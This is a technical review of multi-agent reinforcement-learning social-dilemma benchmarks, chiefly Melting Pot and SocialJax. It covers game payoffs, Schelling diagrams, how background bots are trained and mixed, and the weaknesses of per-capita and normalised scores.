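U_i = r_i − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0),

where r_i is its own reward and the sums run over the other players j. The α term penalises a player for earning less than others, and the β term for earning more. Because players earn their apples at different times, the researchers compared running averages of recent reward rather than the rewards of a single step.

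In Harvest, the commons game, the penalty for earning less improved cooperation a good deal, even when only one of the five agents had it. That agent punished over-harvesters as they got ahead, so they could learn to connect over-harvesting with punishment. In Clean Up, the same penalty did not increase cooperation, but the penalty for earning more did, without requiring punishment. The Harvest result is encouraging for groups that punish, but it depends on defectors that are still learning. In a Melting Pot scenario the policies are fixed, so a punisher can gain only by removing the defector for a while or by triggering a response the defector already has.

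In both games the harm from defection takes time to appear. Hughes and colleagues call a dilemma intertemporal if defecting is the best choice over a short enough horizon. A policy that evaluates its companions by its own recent reward may detect an over-harvester only when the patches are thin. Externality Mushrooms, another Melting Pot game, has no such delay. A red mushroom gives 1 point to the player that eats it, while a green one gives 2 points divided equally among all five players, or 0.4 each. If everyone eats only red mushrooms, too few grow back and the supply runs out, so players who meet red-eaters have to keep eating some green ones.

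### Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt on a map

Melting Pot also turns classic payoff tables into games on a map, with names ending in "in the matrix". Players gather resources, and each type of resource stands for one move in the table, such as cooperating. The beam starts an encounter and does no damage by itself. If a player holds ρ_i units of resource i, the program gives move i the weight

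v_i = ρ_i / (ρ_1 + … + ρ_K),

where K is the number of resource types. The player that fired receives v_rowᵀ A v_col, which is the average payoff when both players choose moves at random with their own weights and A is the payoff table. Both then leave the map, for 5 steps in the two-player version and 50 in the eight-player version, and their inventories go back to one unit of each type.

Suppose one player in the Prisoner's Dilemma has picked up four cooperation resources and its partner has picked up four defection resources. Each player starts with one unit of each resource, so the first now has five cooperation units and one defection unit, while the second has one cooperation unit and five defection units. The first player therefore cooperates with weight 5/6 and the second with weight 1/6.

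| First player | Partner | Weight | First player's payoff | Partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 5/36 | 3 | 3 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 25/36 | 0 | 5 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 1/36 | 5 | 0 |
| Defects | Defects | 5/36 | 1 | 1 |

The cooperator receives 25/36, or about 0.69 points, and the defector receives 145/36, or about 4.03. If the cooperator had noticed what its partner was collecting and picked up four defection resources instead, it would have received 1.47. It cannot see its partner's inventory, so it has to watch what the partner picks up. A single mistake matters little in the two-player version, where trained agents usually have more than 50 encounters in an episode. A policy that needs one bad encounter to recognise a defector loses 0.78 points by it, but a policy that never recognises one loses that amount every time.

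The next table repeats the calculation for all three games, with R, S, T and P as before. The partner again holds four defection resources. The last two columns give the first player's return if it collects four cooperation resources or four defection resources.

| Game | R | S | T | P | Cooperating | Defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0.69 | 1.47 |
| Chicken | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 1.94 | 1.06 |
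| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.89 | 1.78 |

As the sign of P − S implies, withdrawing cooperation earns a policy more points against this partner in every game except Chicken. In the Stag Hunt, the partner has little reason to exploit anyone, because a player that fully commits to defecting gets 2 points whatever the other player does, but could get 4 if both cooperated. Such a partner's defection therefore reflects caution or a fixed habit more than greed.

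Melting Pot's Chicken does not meet one of the conditions that Leibo and colleagues set for a social dilemma, that 2R be greater than T + S. Here 2R is 6 and T + S is 7, so two players that take turns defecting average 3.5 points each per encounter, compared with 3 if both always cooperate. Agapiou and colleagues therefore recommend alternating when the partner copies the focal player's last move. In this game, a player that defects every second time may be offering the best arrangement available, and a policy that treats each defection as an attack would not recognize it.

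Withdrawing cooperation works better in pairs than at the river because it affects only that partner. Gift Refinements has the same advantage. A player can turn one raw token into three more refined ones by giving it to someone else, and both gain if the receiver gives some back. Once a player learns that another never gives any back, it can stop giving to that player and keep trading with the rest.

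### Finding a better partner

In Boat Race, six players pair up for eight races, and a player whose partner flails can do little until the crossing ends. Two players that paddle together move their boat one place every 3 steps. If either flails, the boat has a 10% chance of moving at each step, so moving one place takes 10 steps on average. A bad choice of partner can also end a player's episode, because the program disqualifies anyone who has not reached the far bank after 225 steps.

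One Melting Pot scenario puts a focal player among four bots that flail and one that paddles. If the focal player always gets the partner it picks, picking at random before each of the eight races puts it in a boat with the paddler 1.6 times on average. Trying a new partner each time until it finds the paddler, then staying with that partner, raises the average to 6. The rowing styles look different, so the player can raise the average to 7.2 by facing the other boats during the first race and then going straight to the paddler. A policy that always paddles or always flails would miss most of this gain, which depends on remembering partners and observing the other boats.

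A bad partner does less harm in Coop Mining. A player can mine iron alone for 1 point. Gold gives 8 points to each of two players, but only if exactly two mine it within 3 steps. If trying for gold takes as long as mining a piece of iron, gold has the higher expected reward whenever the chance that exactly one other player joins in is above one in eight. A player that mines only iron harms a gold miner only by making it waste time waiting. The others can see who tries for gold and stay close to them. If nobody tries for gold, a focal player should mine iron alone.

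### Schelling diagrams: checking that a game is a dilemma

A game that looks like a dilemma on paper may not be one in practice, because the returns depend on how well players can cooperate or defect. With two players, a researcher can estimate the four payoffs R, S, T and P. With more players the payoff table gets unwieldy, so Hughes and colleagues use a Schelling diagram, which plots one player's return against ℓ, the number of other players who cooperate. One curve shows the player's return if it also cooperates, R_c(ℓ + 1), and the other shows its return if it defects, R_d(ℓ). The number in brackets is the total number of cooperators.

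The following figures are invented. Four players share a river and an orchard, and apples grow only if at least two of them clean the river. The group harvests 30 apples with two cleaners, 40 with three and 48 with four. A free rider never leaves the orchard, so it eats twice as many apples as a cleaner.

| Others who clean | Return from cleaning | Return from free riding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
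| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 | 12 | 16 |

Hughes and colleagues require that players do better when all cooperate than when all defect, and that a player do better under full cooperation than as the only cooperator. The table meets both conditions, with 12 against 0 in each case. Finally, the defector's curve must be higher than the cooperator's either when few others cooperate (fear) or when many do (greed). The last row shows greed, since a player that stops cleaning when all the others clean goes from 12 to 16. There is no fear, because free riding never yields more than cleaning when fewer than two others clean. If free riders earned only 7 and 11 in the last two rows, nobody would gain by defecting, and the game would not be a dilemma however much a free rider harmed the group.

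The same table shows how a defector can affect a group. If a bot that never cleans replaces one of four cleaners, the other three drop from 12 points each to 8. If one of them then copies the bot, it gains 2 points and the remaining two cleaners lose 3 each. After that nobody gains by switching, because a cleaner that stops goes from 5 to 0 and a free rider that starts cleaning goes from 10 to 8. The bot's defection hurts the group less than a second defection would, so it matters most that the focal players don't copy the bot.

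Hughes and colleagues drew such diagrams for real substrates by changing the game during training to produce cooperating and defecting policies. In Harvest, they stopped some agents from picking apples where few were left. In Clean Up, they removed some agents' ability to clean and gave the rest a small group reward. The diagrams for both games satisfied the conditions.

Perolat and colleagues compared players that zap with players that do not. Late in training, zapping gave a player a higher return whatever the others did, but the average return was highest when seven players did not zap. Earlier, after 500 training episodes, each player that gave up zapping lowered the others' returns, presumably because a player that never zaps leaves more rivals free to harvest. Refusing to zap was therefore not cooperative at that stage. A diagram of these returns drawn at one point in training may not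 hold at another.

The definition for many players also has no condition about taking turns. Melting Pot's Chicken meets this definition but fails the stricter two-player test. If players have different payoffs, a single pair of curves can hide which player has the stronger reason to defect, so Demir and colleagues draw separate curves for each player.

### SocialJax: faster games without held-out co-players

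*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds nine of these games in JAX, a Python library that can run many copies of a program at once on a graphics processor. The set contains Coins, the three Commons Harvest maps, Clean Up, Coop Mining, a mushroom game, a gift game and the eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma. A single copy is slower than the original, running about 1,100 steps per second in Clean Up against 2,700 for Melting Pot's version. With 4,096 copies side by side, the total rises to about 610,000 steps per second when agents act at random.

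Guo and colleagues report that training runs at least 50 times faster than in Melting Pot 2.0 on a machine with 14 processor cores and one Nvidia A100. A billion steps of Coins take less than 3 hours, compared with about 150 or 1,300 hours for the original, depending on the training library. Agapiou and colleagues used the same number of steps to train each exploiter for a single scenario. Small research groups need a lot of this training to produce varied opponents, and it was barely practical for them before.

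Guo and colleagues also drew a Schelling diagram for every game. They trained cooperators on a common reward and defectors on individual rewards, and averaged the results over 30 episodes. On the Open harvest map, a single defector severely reduced everyone else's return. The cooperators had learned to leave many apples unpicked, and the defector ate the last ones in each patch. On the Closed map, only multiple defectors did that much damage, because a defector that had emptied one room still had to find the entrance to the other. In Clean Up, apples grew only with at least three cooperators, and the diagram showed greed as the motive for defecting. The Coop Mining diagram also showed greed, although Agapiou and colleagues liken that game to the Stag Hunt, where the motive is fear. The cooperators tended to ignore the iron, which left more of it for a defector.

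These diagrams reflect the particular policies that were trained as much as the rules of the games. In Coins, ignoring colour is the best reply to a partner that always cooperates, yet the diagram shows the cooperator doing better than the defector with such a partner. The policies labelled as cooperators may also not cooperate very well. In Clean Up, agents trained on a common reward had a return of 970, while agents that gave each partner's reward half the weight of their own reached 1,780. Guo and colleagues suggest that a fully common reward makes it hard for an agent to tell which of its actions helped, and lets it benefit from the others' work without contributing.

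SocialJax, as Guo and colleagues describe it, includes games, training algorithms and measures of behaviour, such as the number of river squares that agents clean, but it lacks the background population held out of training that a Melting Pot scenario also needs. The mixed groups in their diagrams come closest, since they combine common-reward and self-interested policies. Melting Pot's bots would need conversion to work in SocialJax, because they take colour images as input and SocialJax agents receive a grid of numbers. The maps also differ. Using SocialJax's extra speed for a robustness test requires training a set of unfamiliar co-players first.

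## How the background population is built and mixed, and what it can reveal

Adding a new bot to an existing environment creates a different problem with much less work than designing a new environment. Leibo and colleagues build their bots in three steps: specification, training and quality control. Their choices in these steps affect what a focal policy's low score means.

### From a described behaviour to a working bot

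The designer first describes what the bot should do, such as planting only green berries. The substrate's program reports events, such as one player zapping another or eating an apple, and includes who was involved and where. The designer attaches a pseudoreward, an extra reward used only in training, to some of these events. Bots therefore get much clearer feedback than focal policies, which learn from their view of the map and the game's own reward.

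A pseudoreward can produce behaviour that agents trained with current methods don't learn unaided. In Commons Harvest: Partnership, a good partner guards one entrance and leaves enough apples for regrowth. Leibo and colleagues knew from earlier work that agents rarely learn to trust a partner to do its share. In training, they placed invisible tiles down the middle of each apple room and penalised bots for crossing them. The bots learned to treat the tiles as a wall, which in effect gave each one a private room with a single entrance. Agents reliably learn to guard and conserve the apples in such a room. The penalty is absent at test time, but the habit persists. A focal policy then meets a co-player that acts like a trustworthy partner, though it would act the same way beside a player that stole apples.

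Some behaviours depend on what others are doing, which is hard to express in a single pseudoreward. For these, Leibo and colleagues use a method they call the puppet. They train one network to pursue several simple goals, switching the goal at random intervals and rewarding the network for following the current one. The goal g determines how the network blends several component policies π_z:

π(a | x, g) = Σ_z α_z(g) · π_z(a | x),

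where a is an action, x is what the bot has observed, and the weights α_z(g) add up to 1. A short hand-written script then changes the goal when a chosen event occurs. In Clean Up, for example, one puppet cleans the river whenever at least two other players are cleaning, and a more suspicious one waits for three.

Scripted conditions have to fit the number of players. Agapiou and colleagues describe a scenario in which two focal players join five suspicious bots and must get the bots started, which requires at least three focal players to clean. Two players can't meet that condition, so either the description or the scenario contains a mistake. In the 2021 suite, the suspicious bots needed only two others to clean.

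The designer also chooses the bots' training partners. The bots will meet unfamiliar focal policies at test time, so Leibo and colleagues include some partners that are likely to resemble those policies. In their rock-paper-scissors game, bots that specialise in one move train alongside others that receive only the game's normal reward, because a specialist trained only with other specialists might not function among other kinds of players.

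Designers can sometimes select from existing bots. For Allelopathic Harvest, Agapiou and colleagues picked the bots from a wider set that planted the most green or the most red. For Collaborative Cooking, they used a version of the skilled chef from earlier in its training as an apprentice. *RPM* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar idea to training focal policies. It saves earlier versions of the policies, sorts them by the return they achieved, and brings them back as training partners. This varies the partners' skill, but two policies with the same return may differ greatly in how often they attack. Qiu and colleagues leave sorting by behaviour to later work.

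For quality control, Leibo and colleagues run 10 to 30 episodes in which a candidate plays with other fixed bots, some familiar and some not. They reject it if it doesn't do what its pseudoreward was meant to teach. This check is enough to catch a cleaner that never cleans, but it can miss rare behaviour. A bot that was trained not to attack, but does so in one episode out of twenty, has about a 60% chance of not attacking in 10 episodes and a 21% chance of not attacking in 30. Because the candidate plays only with other bots, the check may also miss behaviour that only a focal policy would provoke.

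### Aggressors with no reward for attacking

The aggressors that Agapiou and colleagues kept for the test in Territory received no pseudoreward. They trained beside other bots that did receive one for zapping, which made the map dangerous. The aggressors could earn points only from walls, so they learned to fight to win and hold them. They frequently invade their neighbours and claim the walls they find.

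Rewarding a bot directly for each hit could produce a different kind of opponent. With a bonus of 1 point, one hit would earn as much as holding a dry wall for 100 steps, so the bot might abandon its own walls to chase a player that owns nothing. If a policy withstood this bot, that would be weak evidence that it could withstand a rival that attacks for territory, which is the more likely danger when self-interested agents from different developers meet.

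The indirect method also has a weakness. The aggressor learned behaviour suited to the violent agents it trained with and can't change it during the test, so it may attack peaceful neighbours even when leaving them alone would earn it a higher return. A researcher could check this by comparing the aggressor's return with that of a peaceful bot in the same slot.

Scenarios with similar names do not always contain the same kind of bot. In the 2021 version of Territory: Open, the visiting bot ran around claiming as much territory as it could but rarely fired, and Leibo and colleagues suggested zapping it early. Agapiou and colleagues replaced it with an aggressor like the one just described. A good score in the older scenario is therefore evidence that a policy can handle a greedy neighbour, but little evidence that it can survive an attack.

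In King of the Hill, some bots were rewarded for attacking. Players normally earn 1 point for every step their team controls the central hill. These bots instead earned 1 point for removing an opponent while their team held the hill, and nothing for holding it. Those trained with the V-MPO algorithm learned spawn camping, waiting at the opposing base to shoot players as they reappear. They still play well under the normal rules, probably because their team had to take the hill before they could earn points. Leibo and colleagues recommend running past them straight to the hill, which forces them to come back and defend it in disorder. A focal team that stays to fight at its base may lose even if it shoots well.

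The same pseudoreward can produce opponents of very different strength. Leibo and colleagues also trained bots with A3C under the alternative scheme. On a scale from roughly −1,000 to 1,000, a focal team trained with V-MPO averaged 627.8 points against the A3C bots and −155.9 against the V-MPO bots. It averaged −3.2 against V-MPO bots trained on the normal reward. Changing the bots' learning algorithm therefore made about five times as much difference as changing their reward. Leibo and colleagues describe only the V-MPO bots as spawn campers, so the A3C bots may have differed in tactics as well as strength.

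### Over-harvesters that zap and over-harvesters that don't

Agapiou and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison in two scenarios on the Open map of Commons Harvest. In both, two over-harvesting visitors join five focal players. In one scenario, the visitors zap readily, having trained beside bots with a pseudoreward for zapping. In the other, they are the pacifists that lost points for zapping during training.

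The map and the number of players stay the same, and the visitors ignore the apple stock in both cases, so the comparison should isolate the effect of zapping. If a focal group copes with the pacifists but not with the zappers, the problem appears to be the attacks. If it fails with both, it probably can't protect a patch even from visitors who don't zap.

However, the two pairs differ in skill. The zappers are practised at dodging, but the pacifists may not be, especially if they trained with other pacifists. A focal group that defends its patches with the beam could therefore do worse against the zappers because it keeps missing them, even if the zappers' shots did little harm.

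The visitors may also harvest at different rates. A bot that spends time aiming eats fewer apples, and each focal player it removes stops eating for a while. Perolat and colleagues found that agents in a similar game harvested less sustainably without the beam. A greedy focal group might therefore last longer with zappers than with pacifists, and similar scores in the two scenarios could result from two large effects that cancel out.

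One remedy would be to disarm the zappers at test time by having the program ignore their shots. A disarmed zapper still dodges well and spends steps on firing, so comparing it with the armed version would isolate the effect of the hits. Comparing the disarmed zapper with the pacifist would show how much the other differences matter. Records of the apples each visitor ate and the shots it dodged would help explain the result.

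The 2021 version of the game had no pacifists. Leibo and colleagues put either two or six visiting zappers among sixteen players, and comparing the two cases shows whether more zappers do more damage. All of the zappers also over-harvested, so the number of over-harvesters rose with the number of zappers.

### One aggressor, eight aggressors and bots that do nothing

In Territory: Rooms, going from one aggressor among eight focal players to one focal player among eight aggressors changes both the danger and the opportunities. The lone player has no familiar neighbours and can be attacked from any direction, but the aggressors also fight one another and leave rooms empty. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the lone player's best strategy is often to wait for a battle to end and then claim what the removed players owned. This helps explain why an exploiter earned more among eight aggressors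 than another exploiter did against one. The self-play policy's very low score among the eight could reflect early removal, a failure to take empty rooms, or both.

A researcher could separate the effect of the number of attackers from the effect of losing familiar neighbours by putting one focal player with one aggressor and seven peaceful bots. Agapiou and colleagues have suitable peaceful bots for Territory: Inside Out, including some that claim a moderate area and mostly tolerate their neighbours. But the aggressors on that map may be too strong for the test to distinguish good policies from bad ones. An exploiter trained directly against four of these aggressors did no better than an agent choosing actions at random.

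All three Territory maps also have scenarios with bots that do nothing. These bots claim no walls and don't defend themselves, so they serve as a control for the effect of replacing a familiar player with a harmless one. In Rooms, if one of nine players does nothing, the other eight could each have 12.5% more territory. If the group still loses points, it has a problem other than an inability to repel attacks. Agapiou and colleagues suggest that whoever takes the vacant room may end up with more than it can defend, and that conflict can spread from there.

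If the focal players' score holds steady beside one motionless bot, they may have coped with the change or may not have noticed it. Another scenario puts a single focal player among bots that all do nothing. The player could claim most of the map, so a low score suggests that it doesn't respond to opportunity. In the Rooms version of this scenario, most trained agents did better than the random agent, but some did worse.

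A motionless bot is an imperfect control for an aggressor, because replacing the aggressor with it removes a competitor for walls as well as the threat. The tolerant bot in Inside Out is a better match because it claims walls and sometimes defends them, so it differs from an aggressor mainly in how readily it attacks.

Either control also helps with another difference between training and testing. In training, each policy fills at most one slot per episode, but the independent draws at test time can pick the same policy several times. If eight focal players are drawn from nine trained policies, all eight are different in fewer than 1% of episodes. A drop from the self-play score may therefore come partly from the mix of focal policies, not only from the unfamiliar background players.

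Filling a group with copies of one policy instead of different policies matters more in some games than in others. In Rooms, groups of copies of a single A3C policy averaged 230.2, close to the 236.3 that the nine different policies averaged in self-play. In Clean Up, V-MPO policies trained on the group's average reward earned 188.6 in self-play but only 13.5 when one policy filled every slot, probably because they had divided the work, with some cleaning and others eating.

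That casts doubt on the obvious explanation for their score of 28.4 when playing with three free riders. Suppose two of the seven policies were cleaners. Four random draws would then include neither 26% of the time, and nobody would clean the river in those episodes. Drawing all seven players from the trained policies would show how much of the loss comes from the random draw.

### The choice of partners can decide the winner

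The mix of bots also determines which policy appears most robust. The table illustrates this with a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma using the Melting Pot 2.0 payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0). It gives each policy's total against three partners, and its average when half the partners always defect and half play tit for tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's previous move.

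| Policy | Always cooperates | Always defects | Tit for tat | Half tit for tat, half defectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 50 | 10 | 14 | 12 |
| Tit for tat | 30 | 9 | 30 | 19.5 |
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 | 30 | 15 |

Always defecting scores highest against both pure cooperators and pure defectors, so a test with only those two kinds of partner would rank it first in any proportion. Tit for tat scores 1 point less than always defecting against a defector, because it cooperates in the first round, but 16 points more against another tit-for-tat player. If the partners are only defectors and tit-for-tat players, tit for tat scores higher on average once more than one partner in seventeen plays it.

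Adding pure cooperators reverses the ranking again and makes the most exploitative policy look best, even though the policies themselves have not changed. With equal numbers of all three partners, always defecting averages 24.7, tit for tat 23 and always cooperating 20.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod made this dependence well known through two computer tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, described in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). Entrants submitted programs that played against one another, and tit for tat won both tournaments. Axelrod pointed out that no rule is best regardless of what the others do. A more forgiving rule, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it, but it finished 24th when someone entered it in the second. Leibo and colleagues cite the tournaments as an earlier test of generalisation,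 since each program had to play with other people's entries. Melting Pot's designers chose the background population themselves instead of drawing it from entrants, as Axelrod did.

The scores from the 2021 suite show a similar reversal. In the eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma on a map, when a single focal player visited seven unconditional cooperators, A3C policies trained on their own reward averaged 30.9 and those trained on the group's reward averaged 5.7. When two unconditional cooperators visited six focal players, the self-interested policies averaged 10.7 and the group-reward policies 13.7. The bots behaved the same way in both cases, but in the second, most of a focal player's possible partners were other focal players, so being able to cooperate with one's own group mattered more.

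Qiu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two hunters who train together and always go after a stag. A hunter who keeps chasing the stag catches nothing when paired with a stranger who hunts only hares. Tests in which every partner hunts stags would never reveal this failure.

A bot's label also doesn't reliably predict its effect. Leibo and colleagues put a focal player among reciprocators that cooperate until they have suffered two defections, then defect on everybody for the rest of the episode. They expected the best strategy to be cooperating until near the end. But the self-interested A3C policies, which seem to have mostly defected, judging by their low self-play score, averaged 52.3 among these bots, compared with 30.9 among bots that never retaliate. They averaged 32.9 among reciprocators that forgive no defections. In that version of the game, the player with the lower payoff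 leaves the map for 200 of the 1,000 steps, so a bot may have few chances to retaliate. That would make retaliation weak, but it doesn't explain why the policies scored higher among bots that retaliate than among bots that never do.

### Generous, harsh and spiteful partners in Coins

Agapiou and colleagues give Coins a finer set of partners, with a pure cooperator, a pure defector and four reciprocators that differ in how much they tolerate and how they retaliate. In the table, "wrong coin" means a coin of the partner's colour that the focal player takes.

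| Partner | What triggers retaliation | What the partner then does |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | Three wrong coins within 150 steps | Takes every coin for 150 steps |
| Harsh | One wrong coin | Takes every coin for 100 steps |
| Generous and spiteful | Three wrong coins within 150 steps | Seeks out the focal player's coins for 75 steps, then takes every coin for 75 |
| Harsh and spiteful | One wrong coin | Seeks out the focal player's coins for 50 steps, then takes every coin for 50, if the offences have stopped |

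The owner of a stolen coin loses twice what the thief gains, so stealing from a harsh partner is a net loss as soon as the partner takes one coin in return. The spiteful partners increase that loss by going out of their way to take the focal player's coins, even when doing so somewhat reduces their own reward.

With the generous partners, the most profitable policy is to cooperate mostly but occasionally take a coin of the partner's colour. This differs slightly from the claim by Agapiou and colleagues that the best reply to all four partners is to take only coins of one's own colour. Under their rules, a player could take two of a generous partner's coins in every 150 steps without triggering a response, gaining about 4 points over 300 steps while the partner loses 8. A policy that does well with generous partners and badly with harsh ones may therefore be exploiting that tolerance or making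 occasional mistakes. One that does badly with all four probably takes every coin regardless of colour.

In another scenario, the partner is either a pure cooperator or a pure defector. Taking every coin is the best reply to both, so the focal player doesn't need to identify which one it has met. Mixing defectors with harsh reciprocators would better test whether it can recognize its partner's type, because the best reply would then depend on the partner, as it does in the ten-round mixture of defectors and tit-for-tat players.

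Episode length also matters, because a player that knows there are exactly ten rounds can cooperate with tit for tat for nine and defect in the last, earning 32 points instead of 30. In Coins, an episode lasts at least 300 steps and then ends at random, so players have no known last step to exploit.

Researchers have learned little about trained policies from these distinctions so far. None of the algorithms that Agapiou and colleagues tested learned to cooperate in Coins, so they had no cooperative policy with which to distinguish the generous partners from the harsh ones.

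### What bots that don't learn leave out

A reciprocator reacts to the focal player only in ways its designer scripted. In Clean Up, once five suspicious bots are cleaning, each sees enough others cleaning to continue. Agapiou and colleagues note that the focal players can then free-ride safely. A partner that learned from one episode to the next might stop cleaning for them. Another bot in the same game is "nice" in Axelrod's sense, meaning it starts by cooperating, and it cleans for at least 200 steps whatever the focal players do.

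Bots that don't learn can't search for a policy's weaknesses. If a focal policy never looks behind itself, a fixed aggressor will benefit only if it happens to attack from behind. Finding such gaps requires an opponent that trains against the policy. Scenarios with these bots can also underestimate a policy whose punishments would have taught a learning opponent to behave.

Fixed bots make results comparable because policies trained years apart can face the same opponents. But developers can use the scores to gradually tune their methods to those opponents, even if they never train on the scenarios. Leibo and colleagues propose adding new bots as learning algorithms improve. Keeping the old bots as well would preserve the comparison with earlier results.

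### Separating the causes with eight scenarios

A small factorial design would answer several questions that the existing Commons Harvest scenarios leave open. It would vary whether the bots zap, whether they over-harvest, and whether they are a minority or a majority. On the seven-player Open map, that means eight scenarios, four with two bots and four with five. Agapiou and colleagues already provide the two in which a minority of bots over-harvests, one with zapping and one without.

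The following scores are invented to show how to read the results when two bots join five focal players.

| Two visitors | Harvest sustainably | Over-harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Never zap | 60 | 40 |
| Zap | 50 | 15 |

Here zapping lowers each focal player's score by 10 points if the visitors harvest sustainably and by 25 if they over-harvest. The extra 15-point loss suggests that being zapped also stops the focal players from protecting the apples. If the loss were 10 points in both columns, attack and over-harvesting would look like separate problems, and training a policy to handle one might not help with the other. If the score of 60 is well below the self-play score, the focal players are losing points even with harmless visitors, perhaps by attacking them.

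A designer could create the missing sustainable pacifist by penalising a bot in training both for zapping and for picking apples where few remain. All four kinds of bot should train in one mixed group that includes attackers, so that each practises dodging and skill does not vary with behaviour. As a quality check, the designer should then compare how much each kind harvests when alone and how often it avoids a shot.

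Going from two bots to five would still add offenders and remove familiar partners at the same time. Sustainable pacifists can separate these changes as well. A scenario with two focal players, two over-harvesting zappers and three sustainable pacifists has as many offenders as the minority version, but fewer focal players to deal with them. If the score falls there too, the focal players probably depend on partners they trained with. Each kind of bot should come from several independent training runs, because a single run may produce an unusually strong or weak opponent.

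## What the scores measure and where they mislead

The designer of a test has to decide whose reward counts. Melting Pot's main score, the focal per-capita return, is the mean total reward of the focal players. It excludes the bots' rewards.

### Focal per-capita return

For a game M with N player slots, Leibo and colleagues define the score as

R̄(f | M, c, g) = (1/m) · Σ c_i · E[R_i(π | M)],

where the sum runs over all N slots. The list c has a 1 for every slot that a focal player fills and a 0 for every slot that a bot fills, so multiplying by c_i removes the bots' rewards. The number of focal players is m. For each slot the program draws a policy from the focal population f if c_i is 1 and from the background population g if c_i is 0. The drawn policies together make up π, and R_i(π | M) is the total reward that player i can expect in an episode with them. The E stands for the average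 over all such draws.

Suppose an aggressor joins eight focal players in Territory: Rooms and seizes walls that would have earned them 50 points. The focal per-capita return falls by 6.25, but a score that included the aggressor's return would not show this loss, because the total for all nine players stays the same.

The designers also made this choice because they wanted one clear number for comparing algorithms across very different games. Agapiou and colleagues point out that the total reward of all players would not work because it is always zero in a zero-sum game, whoever wins. They recommend using other measures as well when judging whether agents suit a practical use.

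An average over players doesn't show how losses were distributed. The eight A3C policies averaged 186.4 points with an aggressor in Territory: Rooms. Each may have lost about a fifth of its self-play reward, or the aggressor may have removed one player at the start and left the other seven with 213 points each. The group would have trouble defending its borders in the first case and protecting its weakest member in the second.

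Averaging over episodes loses just as much information. The lone policy among eight aggressors averaged 27.3. It could have earned about 27 points in every episode, or it could have matched the exploiter's 273 in one episode out of ten and died before earning anything in the other nine. Plotting the individual returns would settle both questions.

### What the focal players do to the bots

Because a policy can raise its own return at the expense of others, Leibo and colleagues suggest two secondary measures, partly as an indication of how trained agents might affect people. One is the background per-capita return, the mean total reward of the bots. The other is the equality of the bots' incomes. For B bots with returns r_1 to r_B, it is

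Q = 1 − (Σ_i Σ_j |r_i⁺ − r_j⁺|) / (2B · Σ_i r_i⁺),

where r_i⁺ is the bot's return if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Q is 1 when all the bots earn the same. Leibo and colleagues state that it is 0 when only one bot earns anything, but their formula gives 1/B. With three bots that earn 60, 0 and 0, the double sum is 240 and the denominator is 360, so Q is one third. A researcher who compares scenarios with different numbers of bots should allow for this. Q also takes no account of how much the bots earn, so a focal player that robs them all equally leaves it at 1.

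Whether a high background return is good depends on the bots. If the bots are harmless, a low return suggests that the focal players attacked or exploited them. If the bots are aggressors, a low return may mean that the focal players defended themselves well, and a high return may mean that the focal players gave way.

Leibo and colleagues excluded zero-sum games and calculated these measures only for scenarios in which the focal players were not the majority, to have enough bots to average over. Their figures therefore don't cover groups joined by only one or two strangers, where a habit of shooting every newcomer would cause harm.

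### One policy in every slot

The universalization test consists of the scenarios without bots, in which copies of one focal policy fill every slot. In Territory, copies of an overly aggressive policy destroy one another. In Clean Up, free riders score poorly because nobody cleans the river, and so do policies that clean so much that they rarely eat.

Filling every slot with copies of one policy is most useful for detecting a division of labour that depends on particular individuals. In Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles, a game in which players keep two cycles of reactions running to produce food, policies trained with the OPRE algorithm averaged 237.9 in self-play and at least 138 in every scenario with bots. The average was 1.5 when copies of one policy filled every slot. Each policy had apparently learned one part of the work and relied on others for the rest.

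The test has little to do with defence, though. The A3C policies in Territory: Rooms did almost as well on it as in self-play, but one of them collapsed among aggressors. A policy that always cooperates would do very well in a universalized Prisoner's Dilemma, but any defector could exploit it. Since the test needs no bots, developers can also train policies on it, and a good score then doesn't show that a policy can cope with something new.

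### From points to a score between 0 and 1

Returns from different games are on different scales, so Leibo and colleagues convert them with min-max normalisation. If the lowest return of any agent on a scenario is L and the highest is U, an agent with return R gets the score

S = (R − L) / (U − L).

L is meant to be the average return of an agent that picks actions at random, and U that of an exploiter trained to maximise its own return. This works in Territory: Rooms. Alongside one aggressor, the random agent averaged 9.1 points and the exploiter 203.8, so the A3C policies' 186.4 gives a score of 0.91. Among eight aggressors, the random agent averaged 1.8 and the exploiter 273.4, so the A3C policies' 27.3 gives 0.09. It is fair to conclude that the A3C policies did nearly as well as they could as a group with one aggressor, and very badly when only one of them was placed among eight.

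Rescaling scores from different games and averaging them is still common. *Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Counterfactual Semantic-Social World Models* (2026), for example, sets a random agent's score to 0 and an expert's to 100 in each of three games, then averages the three scores. The experts beat the random agents by 36.69 points in one game and 11.51 in another, so one extra point of return adds 2.7 to the rescaled score in the first game and 8.7 in the second. The average is therefore about three times as sensitive to a point gained in the second game. However, the reference values are fixed and scores can exceed 100, which avoids a problem that Melting Pot has.

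### When the exploiter fails

Melting Pot gives the best agent a score of 1, whether that agent is the exploiter or one of the tested policies. If the exploiter does worse than the best tested policy, that policy gets a 1 even if it also plays badly. Agapiou and colleagues list the scenarios in Melting Pot 2.0 where the exploiter did no better than random play, and warn that the normalised scores there look artificially high. The list covers only 11 of more than 250 scenarios, not counting five where a replacement exploiter succeeded, but many of the 11 matter for testing policies against aggressive or defecting agents.

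| Game | What the focal players face |
|---|---|
| Clean Up | Three free riders join four focal players |
| Commons Harvest: Closed | Visitors that zap and take over the apple rooms |
| Territory: Inside Out | Four aggressors around one focal player |
| Paintball: King of the Hill (three scenarios) | Spawn campers in two of them, an ordinary opposing team in the third |
| Predator-Prey: Random Forest | Five predators, with only unfamiliar prey for company |
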